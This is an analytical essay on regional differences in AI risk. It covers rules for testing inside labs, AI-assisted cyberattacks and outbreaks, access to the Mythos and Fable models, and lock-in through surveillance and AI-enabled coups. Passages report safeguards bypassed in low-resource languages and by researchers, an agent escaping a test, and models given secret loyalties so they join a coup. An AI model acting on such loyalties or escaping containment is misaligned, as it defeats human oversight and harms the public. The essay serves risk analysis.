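California's law goes furthest in regulating what happens inside AI labs. Ireri and colleagues say its definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it. The law also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But if an agent escaped a test and did $5 million of damage to another company, the damage would be far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

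California can affect systems that run elsewhere because its law places duties on developers rather than data centres. Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco, so the law still covers its models even though some of its chips are in Tennessee.

China's measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop such systems without offering them to the public. Under these measures alone, a Chinese developer could test a misaligned model internally without having to complete the assessment that a public chatbot might need. China's other laws on cybersecurity and data could still apply to a laboratory accident.

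The European Union has few frontier developers, but its rules apply to foreign companies that offer models there. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Prabhakar and colleagues note that enforcement depends on whether European and national bodies coordinate and have enough resources. Their comparison covers each government's written policies, so it can't show which developers comply.

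The 2026 testing incidents led the European Commission to examine how far its powers extend. By mid-October it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported, citing Euronews. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing.

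If those lawyers are right, the Commission can control which models companies sell in Europe but has little control over what happens in a San Francisco laboratory before release. Otherwise, Europe can use access to its market to reduce a risk that begins abroad, although strict rules could also push some testing elsewhere. The Commission needs to know which developers run dangerous tests and whether it can legally make them change how they run them. A more precise estimate of Europe's own misalignment risk wouldn't settle that legal question.

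## Misuse: the same tools, unequal defences

Laws on AI developers cover only part of the danger from misuse, because the attacker may live far from both the developer and the victims. The damage from an attack depends mostly on the victims' systems and how quickly their staff can repair them.

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls, so the developer can watch for abuse, block requests and close accounts. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model once people have downloaded copies. Attacks are also becoming cheap. The Bank for International Settlements bulletin *A Mythos moment* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for one complete cyberattack would cost $5,000–$10,000 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with other leading models, and $50–$100 with the cheapest.

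### An attack on a power grid

In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Engineers went to the substations, switched the equipment back on by hand and restored power within about six hours. If the repair had taken ten days, the same attack would have left customers without power for 40 times as long.

State capacity matters at several points in such an attack. Beforehand, the utility has to find and fix flaws in its software, and a regulator may have to make it do so. During the attack, someone has to notice it. Intruders take an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer to others on the network, according to the security company CrowdStrike, cited in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026). A utility with nobody on duty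 at night might not find out until morning. Afterwards, the country needs repair crews, spare parts and enough fuel to keep hospitals and water pumps running.

AI has made software flaws easier to find, but people still have to fix them. Aldasoro and colleagues report that the number of critical software vulnerabilities published each day rose from about 10 in 2022–25 to almost 20 after April 1, 2026, though growth in the software industry may explain part of the increase. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. A fix for a widely used operating system is available in Nairobi and New York at the same time, but if one utility installs it in three days and another in 60, attackers who know about the flaw have 20 times as long to use it against the second.

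### A deliberate outbreak

An attacker who used AI to help cause an outbreak could also be far from most of the victims, but a disease spreads more slowly than malicious software. That gives governments time to limit the harm if they detect it early. If infections double every week, a country that notices three weeks later than its neighbour will have eight times as many cases when it starts to respond.

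The Ebola epidemic of 2013–16 had a natural origin, but countries' responses differed greatly. The virus began spreading in Guinea in December 2013, but health officials did not identify it until March 2014. It killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. In July 2014 an infected traveller flew from Liberia to Lagos, one of Africa's largest cities. Doctors there recognised the disease within days, and health workers traced nearly 900 contacts with help from Nigeria's polio programme staff. Nigeria had only 20 cases and eight deaths.

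Nigeria had a particular capacity that happened to suit the emergency, although it was not a rich country with a strong health system. A general ranking such as the Global Health Security Index could easily fail to capture that capacity. The outbreak Nigeria had to contain also began with one traveller, whereas an attacker might release a pathogen in several cities at once.

Defences against a deliberate outbreak have gaps at each stage. Prevention includes laboratory security and checks on who buys synthetic DNA, but Britain's 2024 guidance on screening DNA orders was voluntary. Detection is weakest where health records are poor. Ledesma and colleagues estimated that countries in sub-Saharan Africa reported only a small share of their Covid-19 deaths, so these countries might also be slow to notice a new disease. Treatment depends on supplies that many countries must import. By the end of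 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, compared with about three-quarters in high-income countries.

Late detection in one country endangers others, so a funder deciding where to improve disease surveillance would need to know about these differences even if its only goal were to protect the whole world.

### Safeguards in different languages

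Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training can work better in some languages than in others. In a 2023 test by Yong, Menghini and Bach, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave harmful help on fewer than 1% of requests in English and about 53% of the same requests in Zulu.

GPT-4 is now an old model. In 2025, government AI safety institutes from several countries tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards were on average only slightly weaker outside English. That gap is much smaller than GPT-4's, but the two tests used different models and requests, so the difference doesn't measure how much safeguards improved.

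Someone in any country could exploit a weak safeguard in Zulu, and the victims could be anywhere, so the weakness doesn't necessarily make South Africa a greater source of harm than other countries or put it at greater risk. The risk is more local when the harm depends on the language itself, as with messages that incite violence against a neighbouring group.

### Who received Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The case is a test of what happens when a company tries to give defenders a powerful tool before attackers get one. Adrian and colleagues note that Mythos was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network without human help, as Britain's AI Security Institute confirmed.

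Anthropic instead offered the model for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

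The programme began with mainly American companies. On June 2 Anthropic extended it to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the organisations. The Financial Times listed 14 countries, according to a TechCrunch story reproduced in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Eight are in Europe, including France and Germany, and the others are Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. None is in Africa or Latin America, though the list may be incomplete.

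Countries outside the programme still benefit when a partner fixes software they use. A Kenyan bank that runs Linux can install the same patch as a German bank. But Glasswing partners have little reason to examine a billing system a contractor built for one Kenyan utility, so its flaws could remain until someone else looks for them.

### The directive of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two newer models built on the same system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both.

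| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5 is public, while Mythos 5 is limited to selected partners |
| June 12 | The US government bars foreign nationals from both models | Anthropic disables both for every customer |
| June 26 | The government approves a limited return of Mythos 5 | A set of US organisations regains access |
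| June 30 | The government withdraws the controls | Fable 5 returns worldwide the next day |

The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It therefore applied according to nationality rather than location. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked Americans as well.

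The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, the order took a tool away from defenders without denying attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere.

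Foreign organisations also had to wait longer for access than some American ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of June 26 allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported, and these were US organisations. When the controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for the programme's international partners. Lutnick said in a second letter that exports of the models no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

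Even close allies could not be sure of access. Techzine reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was invited to join Glasswing and then learned that it could no longer take part.

In the LEAP survey that closed on June 10, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute explained that the order of June 12 didn't count as such a restriction because both models had already been released.

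### Dependence on foreign models for defence

Few institutions could have come to rely on Fable 5 in three days, so the episode gives little evidence of how much damage a longer interruption would cause. But it does show that one government can cut off a defensive tool worldwide within hours. Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that African institutions are especially exposed because they have little AI infrastructure of their own to fall back on or bargain with.

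Hosting a model locally would only partly solve this problem. Abdillahi points out that US export controls generally depend on the technology and the company rather than the server's location, so the US government could order Anthropic to switch off a model running in Nairobi. Using Chinese suppliers instead would create another foreign dependency. Abdillahi expects that developing AI capacity across Africa could take five to ten years.

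A downloaded open-weight model is harder to take away. A central bank that ran one on its own computers could keep using it whatever a foreign government decided. The same property makes these models useful to attackers, but a worldwide ban on releasing them would also remove the most dependable option for countries that distrust foreign suppliers.

By contrast, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, argues in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026) that a country which tries to rebuild existing AI technology within its own borders will stay a generation behind. The essay appeared on June 23, while his government's order was still in force. Helberg may be right about building everything at home, but a country can keep a backup without trying to match the leading American models.

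In *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), the scholar Bulelani Jili puts more weight on institutions, treating Mythos as an issue of institutional capacity as well as access. Jili's earlier essay in African Business, *Building AI on African terms* (2026), argues against relying on local data centres, because a country may remain just as dependent if foreign companies finance, own and run them. In Jili's view, real control requires African institutions to have technical capacity and a say in standards, infrastructure and the use of data.

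The need for capacity is clear in cyber defence. Suppose Mythos finds 400 flaws in the payment software of each of two central banks, and one engineer can check and fix five a week. A bank with 40 engineers will finish in two weeks, while a bank with two engineers will take 40 weeks. Aldasoro and colleagues cite research on firms that also suggests capacity matters, since resilience to cyber risk is strongest when a company combines AI tools with its own AI development.

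Countries can share some of this capacity. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House, describes two options for middle powers. They can align with the United States or China in the hope of gaining access to its models, or they can coordinate with one another. Aligning with either may bring investment and other benefits, but it doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

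Chatham House recommends that middle powers share information about threats and set up rapid response teams that can work across borders. Middle powers already have a loose network for discussing AI risks, whose members include the European Union, Britain, Kenya and Japan. Such cooperation wouldn't give them a model that Washington had withheld, but a Japanese team could help a Kenyan utility restore its systems without that model. To arrange such help, a country would need to know which skills it lacked, and would have little use for a probability of attack.

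Delay matters because a defensive lead doesn't last. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Central Banking (2026) reported that by November 18 the head of one technology company had told a panel that open-source models had reached that level. If so, the first Glasswing partners had a little over seven months to find and fix flaws before anyone could download a comparable tool. Organisations that joined on June 2 had about five and a half months, and those that never joined had no such head start with Mythos.

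### Cybercrime forecasts based on one country

A forecast that sounds general can depend on records from a single country. The LEAP survey asked how AI progress would affect losses from cybercrime, and measured them by the losses that people and organisations report to the FBI, the US federal police. These came to $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert gave these forecasts:

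| AI progress by 2030 | Losses reported in 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

Rapid progress would therefore add about 52% to reported losses in 2031. Experts also gave a one-in-four chance that losses in the rapid scenario would reach $93 billion or more.

Using FBI data makes sense for a survey, because forecasters and the institute scoring them need a consistent record. But most victims outside the United States report to their own police, if they report at all. If cybercrime losses in Kenya rose tenfold, the FBI's total might hardly change. The total could also rise without any increase in crime if more American victims came forward.

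The growth rates might still be informative about other countries. Under rapid progress, the median forecast for 2031 is about 3.3 times the 2025 total. Kenyan losses might grow at a similar rate if criminals used the same tools in both countries, or faster if Kenyan banks were slower to improve their defences. We can't tell from the forecast which of these would happen.

The forecast also measures financial losses rather than the danger to a power grid. Many respondents expected AI-enabled deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to be a main cause of future losses. Financial losses are a poor guide to deaths, since fraud can cost billions of dollars without killing anyone and an attack on a hospital can kill people while adding little to the total. An American police force could use the forecast to plan its budget, but a funder comparing Kenya with Ghana would learn almost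 nothing from it.

### Whether rich countries are more exposed

One objection is that rich, digitised countries have more to lose from cyberattacks, because their hospitals, factories and payment systems depend more on computers and their banks hold more money. In 2017 a computer worm infected over 200,000 systems worldwide and disrupted hospitals across England. A clinic using paper records would have been less exposed.

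Poor infrastructure can protect data by accident. Weeks after that worm, another attack wiped computers at the Danish shipping company Maersk. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in 2018 that the company recovered a vital copy of its network records from an office in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the machine holding it.

The objection is probably right about total financial losses but less convincing about harm relative to a country's size, because rich countries also have more security staff, backups and money for repairs. Many poorer countries are digitising before they have built strong defences. FinDev Gateway (2026), a publisher on financial services for poor people, warns that faster attacks could hit small banks and mobile money companies. It cites an IMF finding that cybersecurity rules for the financial sector are often inadequate in emerging and developing economies.

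Cheaper attacks could also draw criminals towards smaller victims. Suppose one attack in 100 succeeds. At $10,000 an attempt, each success costs $1 million on average, so a criminal would ignore a small lender with $200,000 to steal. At $100 an attempt, each success costs only $10,000, and the same lender becomes a profitable target. Poorer countries would then be less protected by having less money to steal.

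The IMF has warned that developing countries "may be disproportionately exposed to attackers targeting regions with weaker defenses", according to Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats*. This is a judgement about where attackers will go, not a measurement of past attacks. Better records of attacks outside rich countries would help to test it.

Whether total or relative harm matters more depends on the decision. Anthropic estimates that for most Glasswing partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Favouring such partners makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with each grant of access. But Kenya has fewer than 60 million people, so even a company that supplied electricity to the whole country would fall short of that number. If Anthropic also considered what share of a country would lose power and how long repairs would take, it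 might choose different partners.

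## Lock-in: national takeovers and their spread

If a government uses AI to make itself impossible to remove, there may be nobody left who can undo the damage, whereas engineers can restore a power grid after an attack. Such a lock-in could stay within one country, or it could spread as other governments copied the methods or bought the equipment. A single state or company could also become so powerful that it locked in its rule over the whole world. Preventing each of these would depend on different institutions, which might be one country's courts and army in the first case, the companies that sell surveillance systems in the second, and the few laboratories that build the most capable AI in the third.

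### How a regime could become permanent

Dictators have always depended on people who might stop obeying them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this dependence, even in established democracies. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its products, so that military robots pass security tests and later join a coup. A few insiders could keep AI with superhuman skills in hacking, persuasion and strategy to themselves, and use it to gain power until they could seize full control.

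Suppose a president who has lost an election orders 10,000 soldiers to close parliament. If a third of them refuse, the coup may fail. If the president instead has 10,000 drones running on one AI model, how that model was trained determines whether all of them obey. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that developers check their models for secret loyalties and give several institutions access to the strongest systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. Their argument depends on what future systems could do, since past coups all needed human supporters.

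A group that seized power would still have to keep it. Regimes often end because the ruler dies, the successors want something different, or subordinates defect. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at essentially all relevant tasks, could prevent all of this. An institution run by such systems could store an exact digital record of its goals, keep copies in many places and check each new system against the original. They think it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their claim is about what is possible, not how likely anyone is to do it. The institution would also need protection from outside enemies, which they imagine coming from an agreement among most of the world's economic and military powers.

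A dictatorship that controls only one country is usually still exposed to attack from outside. Idi Amin's rule in Uganda ended in 1979 after Tanzanian troops invaded. AI police might have protected him from Ugandans, but they wouldn't have stopped the Tanzanian army. A national lock-in may therefore last only as long as stronger states tolerate it. That can still be a very long time. North Korea's ruling family has held power for decades without AI.

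People could also lose control of their government without a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens, and taxes on AI profits could have the same effect. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws, advised the politicians and prevented protests. Kulveit and colleagues also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where investment in education helped bring about democracy after two generations. A dictatorship that didn't need educated workers would have less reason to invest in education.

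This process would probably work differently in different countries. The United States could tax the profits of its AI companies. If models run from California replaced Kenyan office workers, Kenya would lose the tax on their wages and might have few AI profits to tax instead. Its government could come to depend on foreign lenders rather than on its citizens or its own AI industry. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. A government that lost its supply of chips or foreign models might still need human clerks and police officers.

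### How lock-in could spread

One government might copy another after seeing the other's police put down a protest, or it might buy the same system. Kulveit and colleagues describe another pressure, which affects even governments that don't want to control their people. A state that relies on people for defence and economic planning may fall behind rivals that hand these tasks to AI. If only some countries keep people in these roles, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have the least influence.

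Worldwide lock-in wouldn't require imitation. A state or company with a large enough lead in AI could outproduce everyone else, disable their defences and dictate terms. Conquest or economic dependence would then give it the security that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagined coming from an agreement. A coup in a country that already led in AI could lead to worldwide lock-in because its new rulers would inherit that lead, whereas the new rulers after a coup in Uganda would have no such advantage.

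### The forecast for the ten largest economies

In its LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) Democracy Index would classify as authoritarian in 2040. Two are now, China and Russia. The other eight are democracies (the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada). The median expert expected little change, but gave about a 25% chance that the count would reach at least four, and a 5% chance that it would reach five, if AI progress is rapid. Forecasters who expected higher counts argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

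A count of countries doesn't show which ones change. This example assumes that China and Russia stay authoritarian and that the other eight countries change independently. If each of the eight had a 12% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance would be about 25% that at least two did and 6% that at least three did. If four had a 24% chance each and the other four had none, those chances would be almost the same, at about 25% and 5%. The forecast fits both cases, but the risk in the United States would be 12% in the first and either 24% or zero in the second.

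Global democracy scores can also hide national declines. The EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) found that democracy had stabilised after eight years of decline, with the United States as a "glaring exception". The global score rose by 0.02 points, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Democracy stabilizes globally after eight years of decline, EIU says*, which obscures the decline in the country with most of the world's AI compute.

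V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, is more pessimistic. It found that nearly a quarter of countries were becoming less democratic in 2025. Democracy Without Borders puts the number at 44 countries, which have 41% of the world's population. Ten countries are new to the group, including the United States, Britain and Italy, three of the eight democracies in the LEAP forecast. A country can become less democratic for years without becoming authoritarian, so V-Dem's numbers don't contradict the experts' expectation of little change.

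If Italy became authoritarian, about 59 million people would lose freedoms, but Italy would still depend on foreign companies for frontier AI, and its neighbours could put pressure on it. An authoritarian United States would control the territory where most frontier developers and their chips are, and no democracy with stronger AI would be left to push back. The government could order those developers to build systems loyal to the president, or decide which other countries could use their models, as Washington briefly did with Anthropic's newest models in June.

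The count would also miss a lock-in in China, which is already authoritarian. If its government used AI to make its rule permanent, the count would stay at two. But China has the second-largest share of AI compute, and losing any prospect of political change there would matter to far more people than a change of regime in Italy. For anyone worried about lock-in, how easily people could still replace their government matters at least as much as what kind of government they have now.

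### Evidence from surveillance AI

China also provides the best evidence on whether AI helps an authoritarian government stay in power. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues compared Chinese prefectures, which are administrative areas between a province and a county. They collected 28,023 contracts in which public security agencies bought technology from facial-recognition companies, and matched them with news records of local unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

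Something else, such as a local economic crisis, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect using differences in unrest linked to the weather, since storms and rain affect whether people protest but shouldn't otherwise affect what the police buy. They still found an effect on purchases, and it was somewhat larger.

They then tested whether the technology worked. Weather that usually encouraged protest led to less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more of this AI than elsewhere. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so the result probably wasn't just a sign that these prefectures were more modern.

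Police forces that bought more AI also hired fewer staff afterwards and moved towards skilled desk jobs. This is a small, early example of the change Kulveit and colleagues expect, in which a government needs fewer people to keep order. The purchases helped the industry too. Two years after its first contract following local unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software than it otherwise would have, including products for ordinary businesses. Such companies became three times as likely to start exporting.

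The Communist Party controlled China's courts, press and police long before facial recognition, and Beraja and colleagues don't conclude that the country's political stability depends mainly on AI. Their study can't show whether the same cameras would protect a government without that control, and it covers a much narrower technology than the AI in the coup scenarios.

A second study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), recorded 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 and the United States 215. Relative to its other high-technology exports, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American sales showed almost no such difference. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in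 years of unrest, while mature democracies weren't.

Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest had larger declines in the quality of their elections. The researchers don't claim the purchases caused the declines. A ruler who plans to rig an election may buy cameras as part of the same plan, and arms imports from China rose similarly during unrest. Purchases from the United States during unrest were also associated with a decline, though this result was less certain.

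The most direct evidence of lock-in is a small comparison of countries that experienced unrest. Of the 21 that bought an above-average amount of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. If the purchases made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 11% of the time. The result fits the idea that surveillance AI helps rulers stay in power, but it is weak evidence on its own.

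A government that wants to slow the spread of surveillance AI could still use these findings by watching for purchases in years of unrest, when the risk of repression is probably highest. But restrictions by one exporter may achieve little. Only three of the 23 American companies in the data had banned some of these sales, and a buyer they refused could turn to sellers in China or elsewhere.

### The two effects of state capacity

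The trained staff and reliable records that help a state contain cyberattacks and epidemics would also help a government suppress its opponents. For example, a national register that helps health workers trace people exposed to a virus can also help police find people who attended a protest.

Which effect dominates depends largely on whether courts, elections and a free press can stop a government from abusing its power. Mature democracies in the export study bought an average of 18 surveillance systems each, about twice as many as autocracies and weak democracies, partly because they are richer. Yet Beraja and colleagues found no clear decline in the quality of mature democracies' elections when they bought from China. Ranking countries' lock-in risk by number of purchases would therefore put many of the wrong countries at the top.

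An index that treats state capacity as protection against every AI risk would make a similar mistake. Suppose an index gives two invented countries up to 10 points for emergency response and up to 10 for independent courts and elections:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency response | 9 | 4 |
| Courts and elections | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

The two countries face different risks despite their equal totals. Country B is more likely to lose people in an AI-assisted epidemic, while Country A is more likely to have a ruler who can't be removed. If Country A raised its response score to 10 by giving the police a new surveillance network, its total would improve while its risk of lock-in grew. Anyone extending Gandhi and colleagues' framework to lock-in would have to report the strength of courts and elections separately.

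Weak states are also at risk, because they can buy capacity. The median Chinese deal with a known price cost $22.5 million, which many poor governments could afford. Countries with no domestic investment in AI were also especially likely to import surveillance AI from China. A ruler with few competent officials might gain the most from a system that needs fewer of them. But the equipment may not work without reliable electricity and records, and the export study measured sales but not whether the cameras stayed on.

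### Whether small states matter

Lock-in in a small state is nearly irrelevant to worldwide lock-in through dominance. A dictator in Togo, one of the countries that V-Dem newly lists as becoming less democratic, has no frontier laboratory and no prospect of controlling other countries through AI. Small buyers probably also do little to finance the technology. China's public security agencies signed more than 100 times as many contracts as the 250 recorded export deals, so Chinese companies would have had a large market without foreign customers.

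Size is a poor guide for a few countries, though. The United Arab Emirates has a small population, but the vast data centre campus planned for Abu Dhabi could give its rulers influence over AI that most larger countries lack. A takeover can also matter without affecting the rest of the world. About 9 million people live in Togo, and a dictatorship they could never remove would be a disaster for them and their descendants, which the African Union or a foundation that supports democracy in West Africa could not ignore.

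The opposite view is that what happens in small states predicts what will happen elsewhere. The export study supports this for countries with similar institutions. If surveillance AI helps one weak democracy's government survive protests, another government facing protests may well buy it, and that second government's opponents could learn from the first country's experience. But the study provides little evidence about the smallest states, because its main analysis covers only the 100 largest economies, where there were enough sales to study.

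The same study gives less reason to expect Germany to follow Togo, since mature democracies didn't buy more of the technology during unrest. AI-enabled coups might even happen in major powers before small states, because the systems they require would probably reach the American or Chinese government, or the companies that build them, years earlier. West Africa would therefore be the wrong place to watch for the first warning of such a coup. People with access to a frontier model's training are best placed to notice a secret loyalty in it, and most of them work in a few American and Chinese cities.

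## Directing safety money by region: a worked test

A foundation with $10 million could pay people in San Francisco to check frontier models for secret loyalties, or buy backup power for clinics in Kenya. Regional risk estimates might help it choose, but they also cost money. Economists use a method called value of information to decide whether such estimates are worth buying. They compare the result the foundation expects from its best choice now with the result it would expect if it could learn more before choosing. If it would make the same choice whatever it learned, the information is worth nothing for that decision.

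### Splitting an average in medicine

Health economists have used this reasoning to work out when an average is good enough. In *The Value of Heterogeneity for Cost-Effectiveness Subgroup Analysis*, Espinoza, Manca and colleagues (2014) calculated how much a health service gains by making separate decisions for different patient groups. Separate decisions can help because a treatment that is poor value on average can still be good value for some patients.

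Their example was a heart condition that doctors can treat either invasively or conservatively. On average, the invasive treatment cost £21,960 for each extra quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life in full health. With a limit of £20,000 per QALY, a health service making one decision for everyone would reject it. Yet it was the better choice for about a third of the patients in the data. The table shows how much health the service would gain by dividing about 557,000 patients into groups and choosing the best treatment for each:

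| Number of groups | QALYs gained compared with one decision for everyone |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5,811 |
| 4 | 7,178 |
| 8 | 8,131 |
| 16 | 9,400 |
| 49 | 10,971 |

Splitting patients into 49 groups adds about a week of healthy life per patient. Splitting them into just two, by whether they have diabetes, achieves just over half of that gain. If regional AI risk follows a similar pattern, a funder could get much of the benefit by comparing a few large blocs, without forecasts for 195 countries. Splitting doesn't help when the same treatment is best for every group.

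A breakdown is therefore worth the improvement from choosing separately, minus the cost of obtaining and using it. That cost was low in the heart example because doctors already record all six characteristics that define the groups. It can be much higher when someone has to collect the data first, and *Tackling heterogeneity* (Phelps, 2014), an editorial in the same journal issue, counts the supporting research as part of the full cost. Espinoza and colleagues left out age and sex, although both affected the results, because refusing treatment on those grounds would invite ethical criticism. A foundation might have similar reasons not to exclude a country simply because its people are expensive to help.

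### Choosing between three regions

The same calculation works for a funder choosing where to spend $10 million. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance that a global catastrophe originates in a region is 4% for region A, 2% for region B and 0.1% for region C. If these chances are independent, the world avoids catastrophe only if none starts in any of the three regions, so the worldwide probability is 1 − (0.96 × 0.98 × 0.999), or about 6.0%.

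The same $10 million would cut A's risk by a tenth, B's by a quarter or C's by half:

| Where the grant goes | Regional risk before | Regional risk after | Worldwide figure after | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 3.6% | 5.62% | 0.39 |
| B | 2% | 1.5% | 5.53% | 0.48 |
| C | 0.1% | 0.05% | 5.97% | 0.05 |

B is the best choice even though A is twice as dangerous, because the benefit is the level of risk multiplied by the share of it that the money removes. Another $10 million might change little in A, for example, if its laboratories already have large safety teams and B's have hardly any. A funder who looked only at the level of risk would choose A, and one who looked only at the percentage cuts would choose C.

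Choosing B over A lowers the worldwide probability by an extra 0.09 percentage points. If a catastrophe means 830 million deaths, the threshold in the LEAP survey, B saves about 730,000 more lives than A in expectation.

In practice, a funder wouldn't know the effect of each grant so exactly. Suppose the grant in B might cut its risk by a quarter or by only a twentieth, and the funder thinks these are equally likely. Funding B then has an expected reduction of about 0.29 points, compared with 0.39 for A, so A is the better choice. A study that revealed the true effect would let the funder switch to B half of the time, raising the expected reduction to about 0.44 points. If a smaller grant achieves proportionately less, the study is worth buying at any price up to about $1 million, a tenth of the budget. A real study would leave some doubt, so it would be worth less.

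By contrast, a study of C's risk would be hard to justify. In the original example, C's risk would have to be about 1%, ten times the estimate, for C to replace B as the best choice. Regional estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so even if a study put C's risk at 1%, that result might be due to error.

### When risk moves

A grant can also move risk from one region to another. Suppose the grant in A pays for a campaign that persuades A's government to restrict risky experiments, and some developers respond by moving theirs to B. If a third of the risk removed from A ends up in B, the worldwide figure falls by about 0.26 points instead of 0.39. A funder who measured only what happened in A would overestimate the grant's worldwide effect by 50%.

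The best region to fund can change if some of the risk removed from one region moves to another. If more than about 18% of the risk removed from B moved to A, and none of the risk removed from A moved elsewhere, the grant in A would be better. The share that moves matters more here than whether A's risk is exactly 4%.

Safety improvements can also spread. Suppose the grant in A pays for research instead of a campaign, and developers in B use the published results to cut their risk by a twentieth. Funding A would then reduce risk by about 0.49 points in total, slightly more than funding B would.

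Which of these happens depends mostly on the kind of project. A restriction in one territory gives developers a reason to leave, but a published method for finding secret loyalties does not. The funder needs to know where developers could go and who else could use the results, which a list of national risk levels doesn't show.

### Global and regional losses

So far the funder has been trying to prevent a global catastrophe, but C might also face a disaster of its own. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI-assisted epidemic that would kill 500,000 people in C and nobody elsewhere, and $10 million of preparation would halve that chance. The preparation would save 25,000 lives in expectation. Cutting the chance of 830 million deaths by 0.003 percentage points would save about as many.

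The grant in B would save about 4 million lives in expectation, 160 times as many as the preparation in C. But no real grant of $10 million is likely to lower the worldwide figure by 0.48 percentage points. The main funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) expect to give about $1.85 billion in total this year. If every $10 million of that achieved as much as the grant in B, a year's funding would lower the risk by almost 90 percentage points, which is impossible because the total risk is only 6%.

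A more realistic test is whether a $10 million grant can lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.003 percentage points, which would make the two uses equal. If the grant had the average effect of this year's funding, the whole $1.85 billion would have to lower the chance by about 0.56 points to meet that threshold. LEAP's median forecasts for 2050 put the risk at 5% if AI progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow, so the funding would have to remove about a ninth of the risk in the rapid case and more than half in the slow one.

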